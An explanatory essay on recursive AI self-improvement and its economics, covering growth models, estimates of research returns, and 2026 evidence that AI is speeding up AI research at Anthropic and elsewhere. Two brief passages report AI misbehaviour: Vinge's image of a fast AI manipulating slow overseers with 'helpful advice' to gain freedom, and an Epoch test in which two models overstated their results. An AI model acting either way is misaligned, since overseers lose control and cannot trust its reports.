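The same copying would speed up growth, and Hanson expects output to double every few weeks. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) reached a similar result with a simple growth model that covers ordinary AI as well as ems. Growth could easily rise tenfold or more, while wages fall as fast as the price of computers. If that price halved every two years, a $50,000 salary would fall to about $1,600 in ten years.

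Wages might rise before the economic singularity, so rising wages would be poor evidence that it is far away. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs they are best at, which makes human workers more valuable and raises their pay. Pay falls only later, when computers can take over most of the remaining jobs.

In this economy the loss of livelihoods and the growth explosion happen together, because they have the same cause. The technological singularity happens at the same time if great speed alone counts as superintelligence. An em running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, and no unaided human could follow an economy full of such ems. But Vinge called minds that are merely faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind would have any human insights even after a thousand years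 of thinking.

In Hanson's future, very few people are enhanced. He expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive originals. Everyone else would stay biological and need investments or a share of someone else's wealth to live on.

A review at Econlib (2016) argues that Hanson exaggerates the difference between ems and ordinary AI. If employers can choose whom to copy, they may well choose the most robot-like people. Human workers would then gain little from competing with copies of people instead of ordinary AI.

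AI has also developed differently than Hanson assumed. *The Age of Em* supposes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. By December 2026 language models could do a great deal of expert work, and nobody had emulated a human brain. Much of the economic argument still applies, because a company can copy a trained AI model as easily as an em. But Hanson's forecast that emulated human minds will do the work now looks unlikely.

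### The loop and the main objection to it

For people to keep up with machines, AI and human enhancement have to improve each other in a loop. AI helps scientists develop better drugs, implants or software tools. These make the people who use them better researchers, and some of them build better AI, which helps develop the next enhancement. Kurzweil expects AI to help develop enhancements. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes his prediction that people will build brain-computer interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". But if AI is already superhuman by then, it is hard to see why it would need enhanced people to improve it further.

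Hanson made an early version of the main objection to this view in 1994. He imagined "cyborgs", people with many artificial additions to their brains and bodies. Until human-level AI existed, the additions would be much less useful without the human brain inside, so people would remain productive and keep working. Once everyone could own loyal human-level AIs, there would be "hardly any point in working", except for pleasure.

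Kurzweil's own figures strengthen the objection. He expects the artificial part of a merged mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part soon after people connect to the cloud. An AI company could then leave out the brain and lose almost nothing, unless the brain did something the rest of the system couldn't.

The usual reply is that people would still supply goals, judgement and oversight. Vinge's wish for software that takes guidance from its users was an early form of this idea. Narayanan ended his keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". This fits his prediction that many professionals will become more like crane operators.

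A calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with machines working for 90 and people spending the other 10 deciding what to do next. An enhancement then lets people decide twice as fast.

| Speed of the machines | Length of the project | Length if people decide twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 100 days | 95 days |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 14 days |
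| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | 5.9 days |

As the machines speed up, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the project's time, so enhancing them becomes more valuable. The loop could grow stronger even as people did a smaller share of the work. But if the machines also made the decisions, and made them a hundred times faster than people had, the project would take one day. A company racing its competitors would accept the slower schedule only if human decisions were clearly better or the law required them.

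Judgement is therefore the least secure of the three roles, because people keep it only while they judge better than machines do. Setting goals is more secure, since an owner can decide what a machine is for without being cleverer than the machine, much as shareholders can direct a company whose staff know far more than they do. But setting goals doesn't require enhancement, and it may not require many people or much of their time. Humans could stay in charge while most of them had no way to earn a living.

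Enhancement might matter most in overseeing AI. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One second for the masters would be almost twelve days for the prisoner, who would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Faster and cleverer overseers would be harder to fool, which would make AI safer to use. But they wouldn't necessarily help to build the next version, so this only partly supports the idea of a loop between AI and human enhancement.

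Governments could also try to keep people useful by choosing which machines to encourage. David Wood's post on dw2 describes a policy of automating tedious work while giving people better tools for work they find meaningful. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson supports this approach because he fears that AI designed to imitate people will concentrate wealth and power, and leave everyone else unable to improve their position. Wood points out that the policy would mean resisting any improvement that let machines do the meaningful work alone. A country would have to give up more of these improvements as AI got better.

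## When self-improvement compounds and when it fades

When AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement gives a company more or better machine researchers, which can find the next improvement sooner. But researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Self-improvement compounds if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and fades if it grows more slowly.

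*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two copies. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the two copies write the next three papers in a month and a half, later doublings come even faster, and the number of copies reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the two copies need three months to write six papers, and the next four copies need four and a half months to write 18. Progress then slows down even though the number of copies keeps growing.

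### The equation for ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, which here means how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by 29% each time the technology doubles. If β is 0.3, it falls by 19%.

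With a constant number of human researchers, technology would therefore grow at a slower and slower percentage rate. Jones suggested that technology has grown exponentially anyway because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI changes the equation because a better AI is itself more labour. If machines do all the research, *L* equals the company's computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Putting this into the equation gives the version that Ord discusses:

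rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Suppose the company gets no more chips, so *C* stays the same. When *A* doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return to research, λ/β, is greater than one. The return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

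When λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a constant percentage. The intervals then add up to a finite total, and the curve becomes vertical at a date called the asymptote:

time to the asymptote = time for the first doubling ÷ (1 − 2^−(λ − β))

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.5, the return is 1.2, the second and third doublings take 5.6 and 5.2 months, and the model reaches its asymptote after about 7.5 years. If β is 0.3, the return is 2, the second and third doublings take 4.9 and 4.0 months, and the model reaches its asymptote after about 2.7 years.

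AI would become a thousand times as efficient after 3.7 years in the slower case and 2.3 years in the faster one. If efficiency instead kept doubling every six months, the same gain would take five years. A return slightly above one therefore makes little difference at first, and employers might have several years to adopt AI before the acceleration became dramatic.

Eth and Davidson use *r* for the return to research, λ/β, whereas Ord uses it for the whole exponent on *A*, 1 + λ − β. In the faster case above, *r* is 2 for Eth and Davidson but only 1.3 for Ord. The two are easy to confuse because progress accelerates when *r* is above one in either sense, but an exponent of 2 would mean a far faster explosion than a return of 2. In the units used in Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, and an exponent of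 1.1 gives one at time 10.

How fast progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so the return doesn't determine that either. Li and colleagues quote Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give a return of 1.39. Each doubling then takes 24% less time than the last. With the same return but a λ of 0.6, each doubling would take only 11% less time.

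A λ above one is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most economists assume that λ is at most one, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave a reason to expect a higher λ for machines. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, but each part of one large machine could quickly access all the knowledge stored in the others.

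### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate the return before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
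| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as today's leading AI. The estimate for image recognition is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who had published in the field, which doesn't account for their skill or computing power.

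The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable. Algorithms for large problems typically became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, but most of those programmers were not trying to invent better algorithms.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates upwards, to a best guess of 1 to 4. They thought the return might double because companies also improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them tools. It might double again because of new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Other published estimates are mostly in the lower part of that range. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the return at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A comparison in Tadepalli's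 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also includes a 2025 estimate of 1.9 for language models.

All these figures come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, which a company couldn't keep expanding if it had a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their best guess to between 0.5 and 2.

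That range covers very different futures. The table below shows how long AI would take to become 100,000 times as efficient if the first doubling took one month and extra researchers never duplicated work. Aschenbrenner compared a gain of that size to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Return to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | More than 8,000 years |
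| 0.7 | 35% longer | 33 years |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 2.7 years |
| 1 | The same | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.4 months |

Self-improvement compounds when its return is above one and fades when it is below, but this threshold isn't a good guide to which singularity comes first. With a return of 0.9, self-improvement fades, but AI still becomes 100,000 times as efficient in under three years, probably before most employers have reorganised around the first automated AI researchers. With a return of 0.7, the same gain takes a generation. Even then, AI would become roughly 30 times as efficient in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is broadly similar to today's pace when growth in computing power is included.

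Eth and Davidson estimated a 30% to 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware after AI had automated its own research. They expected hardware to keep improving in practice, which would make acceleration more likely.

Returns cannot stay above one forever, because a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence. But the limit might be far above human level. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, whereas the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If the estimate for the brain is right, AI training could become about a hundred times as efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

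### Limits from chips, training runs and data

The need to run experiments is the main reason for lowering the estimates, because adding machine researchers doesn't add chips to test ideas on. Better software eases the shortage because each experiment then needs less computing power. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

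However, small experiments might become less informative as the best models advance. An idea that helps a model the size of GPT-3 might do nothing for one many generations ahead. Each time computing power grew, past researchers could also look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy gains. Machine researchers with fixed hardware couldn't do this, so they would run out of easy gains sooner. Nobody has measured this effect, so the reduction to between 0.5 and 2 is a guess.

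Training also takes time. In 2025 the best models took about three months to train, and a machine researcher can't use an improved training method until a model trained with it is ready. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, concludes that this would slow the acceleration without stopping it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs instead of improving models. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time to halve the length of a training run, so the acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

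That result assumes companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. If full automation arrives suddenly, the delay is much longer. In one of the note's simulations, progress takes 5 months to reach infinity without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought therefore thinks such an acceleration is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs have shortened to a month or less by the time it begins, or companies find large gains that need no retraining.

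Good training data could also run short. Companies now pay human experts for examples and build exercises from software that people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this supply runs out once AI surpasses the experts, and that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. It predicts that this need will slow progress but not stop it, because AI can already learn superhuman skills by practising and keeping what works. The argument is more convincing for skills that a computer can check than for research taste.

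### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. This assumption is harmless for human researchers but may not be for machines. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and multiplying their number by a million again makes it about 4,000 times faster still.

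*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI (Trammell, 2026), argues that adding researchers can speed up research only so much. Engineers trying to make a robot factory twice as efficient have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. They won't finish in ten minutes, however many of them there are. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can at least double its output, because they can make more of the same product, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

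Trammell applies this to AI research. Some experiments have steps that must happen in order, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. A million machine researchers also need a million useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results.

Trammell therefore adds to the usual model a measure of how well current technology can divide research among many workers and recombine the results. If this ability improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates without limit but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

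Machines might be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experimental records without years of education. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many copies can usefully work together. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

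The argument weakens every estimate of the return to research. There have rarely been enough human researchers to reach the limit Trammell describes, so it can't be located from past data. An experiment could look for it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and seeing when additional agents stop helping. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, and mainly doubts that anyone can forecast its timing from past growth rates.

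### Why the length of each cycle matters

The equation for ideas treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next, but a company has to finish an AI model before the model can do research. The loop's generation time is how long one full turn takes.

Ord proved in 2026 that a self-improvement loop with separate turns reaches a true mathematical singularity only if it meets two conditions, both of them necessary. The time per turn has to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period, and the total gain from those turns has to grow without limit.

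If successive turns of self-improvement take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their total time still grows without limit. There is then no singularity, even if AI improves enormously on every turn. If the turns instead take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and there is a singularity even if AI improves by the same modest amount each time.

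Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, in which computer speed doubles after two years, then one, then half a year and so on, meets both conditions. The original was slower. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers halved the cost of computing every four years, and that the halving time would fall to two years once there were as many machine computer scientists as human ones. His equations reached infinity in 4.6 years if a year's spending on machines, at the initial price, could buy a workforce as large as the human one. With a tenth of that spending they took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.5. He thought infinity was "a bit high" but that a hundredfold increase in 11 years was very likely.

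Suppose each turn of the loop in Ord's version must take at least three months. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling takes three months.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
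| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |
| 7.75 years | – | About 1 million times |

The minimum prevents the singularity, but speed still grows sixteenfold every year. Employers who needed a decade to adopt AI would be hardly better off than if the singularity had happened.

Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Writing better instructions for an AI agent can take seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes months. Inventing a new way to make chips can take decades, and loops that pass through the wider economy or human biology may also be slow.

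Ord therefore describes an explosion in several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As machines take over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Progress finally levels off as AI approaches the first limit it meets, such as the best possible software for its chips.

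The plateau in the growth rate depends on each turn improving AI by the same percentage. If each turn brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Li and colleagues find this in a model with a fixed delay before an improvement affects research. With a return of 1.2 and a three-month delay, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by about 20% every three months.

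This kind of growth is called doubly exponential, and Ray Kurzweil has long argued that technology follows it. If a technology doubles once in its first year, twice in its second and four times in its third, it will be 128 times as good after three years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the pattern in two steps. Better computers help people learn how to build better computers, which by itself gives ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise exponentially too. Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy.

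His evidence was that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. His more recent figure of about sixteen months suggests that doubling has since slowed. The extra acceleration in his derivation also comes from growing budgets rather than self-improvement, so the derivation barely applies to a company with a fixed supply of chips.

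These distinctions make an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the growth rate would rise steadily, but Ord shows that this pattern could continue for ever without a singularity. Nobody can tell from a few months of growth rates what will happen later, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels not yet reached. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

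Some measures of AI could also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, even if it could do nothing else. Conversely, change could become too fast for people to follow without any quantity approaching infinity. A tenfold speed-up of research might be enough, even if it never increased further.

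### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Another weakness of the equation for ideas is that it adds all research labour into a single total, and so treats any good researcher as replaceable by enough poor ones. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

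Tadepalli's October 2026 paper divides research into many tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, as Jones and Tonetti do for the whole economy. AI can then improve by becoming more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, meaning the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do. With computing power and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency each have a return above one, because the lower return determines the long-run result.

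Greater AI efficiency can raise research output only so far, because humans still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and those tasks come to cost nothing. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, research output could rise to at most about 370 times what the human staff could produce alone. It could rise further only if AI learned to do more of the tasks.

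Greater capability alone isn't enough to make self-improvement compound either. Suppose a company employs 1,000 human researchers and has chips that can do the work of another 9,000. If AI learns to do every task but doesn't become more efficient to run, the company stays at the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. Progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli estimated the return for efficiency by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI was becoming about 2.5 times as efficient on a fixed set of tasks, while the research staff of leading AI companies was growing about 2.4-fold. The estimate was 1.07, barely enough for acceleration, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

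Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before, and attributed a little under half of the trend to better software. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

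When Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, both returns were above one in 49% of them. That share depends on which values seemed reasonable to include, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are better evidence about what would limit progress. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of them. Progress showed a lasting acceleration in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest growth in efficiency, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

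Efficiency is also the quantity on which the evidence disagrees most. One estimate, based on the falling price of models that can reach a fixed score on a science test, is that it grows 3.2-fold a year. Another study retrained older designs to see which changes had helped, and found that improvements that work equally well at any scale had added only about 9% a year. If the true figure is near the lower end, self-improvement would fade on fixed hardware however capable AI became.

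Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which probably makes it too optimistic. It also treats superhuman judgement about what to research as only a gain in efficiency on that task, which might make it too pessimistic. And it assumes that humans always do some share of the research, however small. If AI did all of it, human tasks could no longer hold progress back, and the outcome would depend on whether the cost of machine labour fell faster than ideas became harder to find.

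## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI already does much of a company's research, the company's models should be improving faster than before. Outsiders could rarely check this, because AI companies keep most of the relevant data secret. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine some of its data. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed public evidence.

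### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR depends on donations and took no payment for the work, although AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

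METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of METR's case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

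| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. The lower figure for all developers is a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the comparison exaggerates the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

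A one-off jump would also mean something different from a lasting change of pace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that anyone looking only at public models could see just a single jump at Mythos. Including the unreleased models in METR's data makes that harder to believe and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the points well. If so, Anthropic has still sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

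### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged progress to be behind it as recently as July.

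More computing power is the obvious rival explanation, but Lorica reports that METR was confident it could rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training. A new training method is harder to rule out. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Part of METR's baseline period predates them, so the switch to reasoning models could account for some of the difference METR measured. People's ideas can also speed up AI progress, and benchmark scores alone give little indication of whether an improvement came from people or AI.

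METR presumably saw better evidence about causes, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. METR said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Readers can dispute the 1.9 figure because they can see the points on the graph, but they have to take the 80% figure and the absence of obvious bottlenecks largely on trust.

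Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research a great deal, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of that report. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the indicators in the private version.

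Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its assessment or see the unredacted version, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's companion to the assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. The estimate of 1.97 has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish it from 2, so the dispute about the threshold is mostly about how cautious to be.

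### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much research their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading work under supervision falls short of replacing the supervisor.

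OpenAI counted finished tasks instead. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% when they monitored training runs but only 25% when they wrote code for running models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but it could have sold at least some of that computing power to customers, so it must think the agents are useful.

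These success rates don't measure how much faster the research went. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents and presumably avoid those the agents would fail. A failed attempt also takes up staff time, since somebody has to notice the failure. If the hardest tasks hold up a project, finishing the others sooner saves little time.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement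 a major factor in its recent gains.

The two statements could both be true. Recursive self-improvement can contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if improvements get harder to find about as quickly as AI's help grows. In that case, Google DeepMind might have slowed down without its AI tools. It's also possible that things changed between October and late November, or that Kavukcuoglu was speaking loosely. In any case, the finding is a good reason not to assume that every leading company has sped up as much as Anthropic.

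### Whether AI can do the inventive part

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested AI models on a task closer to invention, which was to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Epoch chose a method that the first two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are much weaker evidence that AI can invent one.

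The test covered one problem, and a company can run thousands of agents on many problems and keep the few good results. Still, the failures suggest that Anthropic's acceleration comes more from AI quickly carrying out and testing people's ideas than from AI having deep new ideas.

METR found a similar weakness in its tests of public models, on which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, which fits the expectation that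 machines would acquire research taste later than coding skill.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cites some evidence on the other side, a comparison by Anthropic of how well its models and its researchers made research decisions. Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. A company can define a decision narrowly enough for a model to do well, and picking the next experiment is easier than picking the next research programme. But research taste is made up partly of such small decisions, and the models are getting better at them.

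### Why more code is not equally more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated what the figure would mean if each new line of code were as good as an old one. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, the amount of research they do is then multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of their time:

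8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. This exceeds the twofold limit that applies when coding takes half a researcher's week and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. But in that case researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, because they couldn't do more than twice as much of the other work. So if researchers who write eight times as much are behaving sensibly, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, for instance when a researcher runs many automated experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

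Kwa found that the answer barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, which the elasticity of substitution measures.

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it as it gets easier, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in time spent and in speed-up nearly cancel out.

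The weak point is the assumption that new code is as good as old code, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In one METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Kwa discounts Anthropic's code by the middle of that range and allows for AI helping most with unimportant code, productivity rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. Some researchers may also write more code because working with AI agents is fun. Considering all this, Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

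Researchers also need computing power, and AI assistance doesn't supply any. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same computing power, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling its speed would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. An eightfold increase in code therefore speeds up research less than twofold, even before any discount for bad code.

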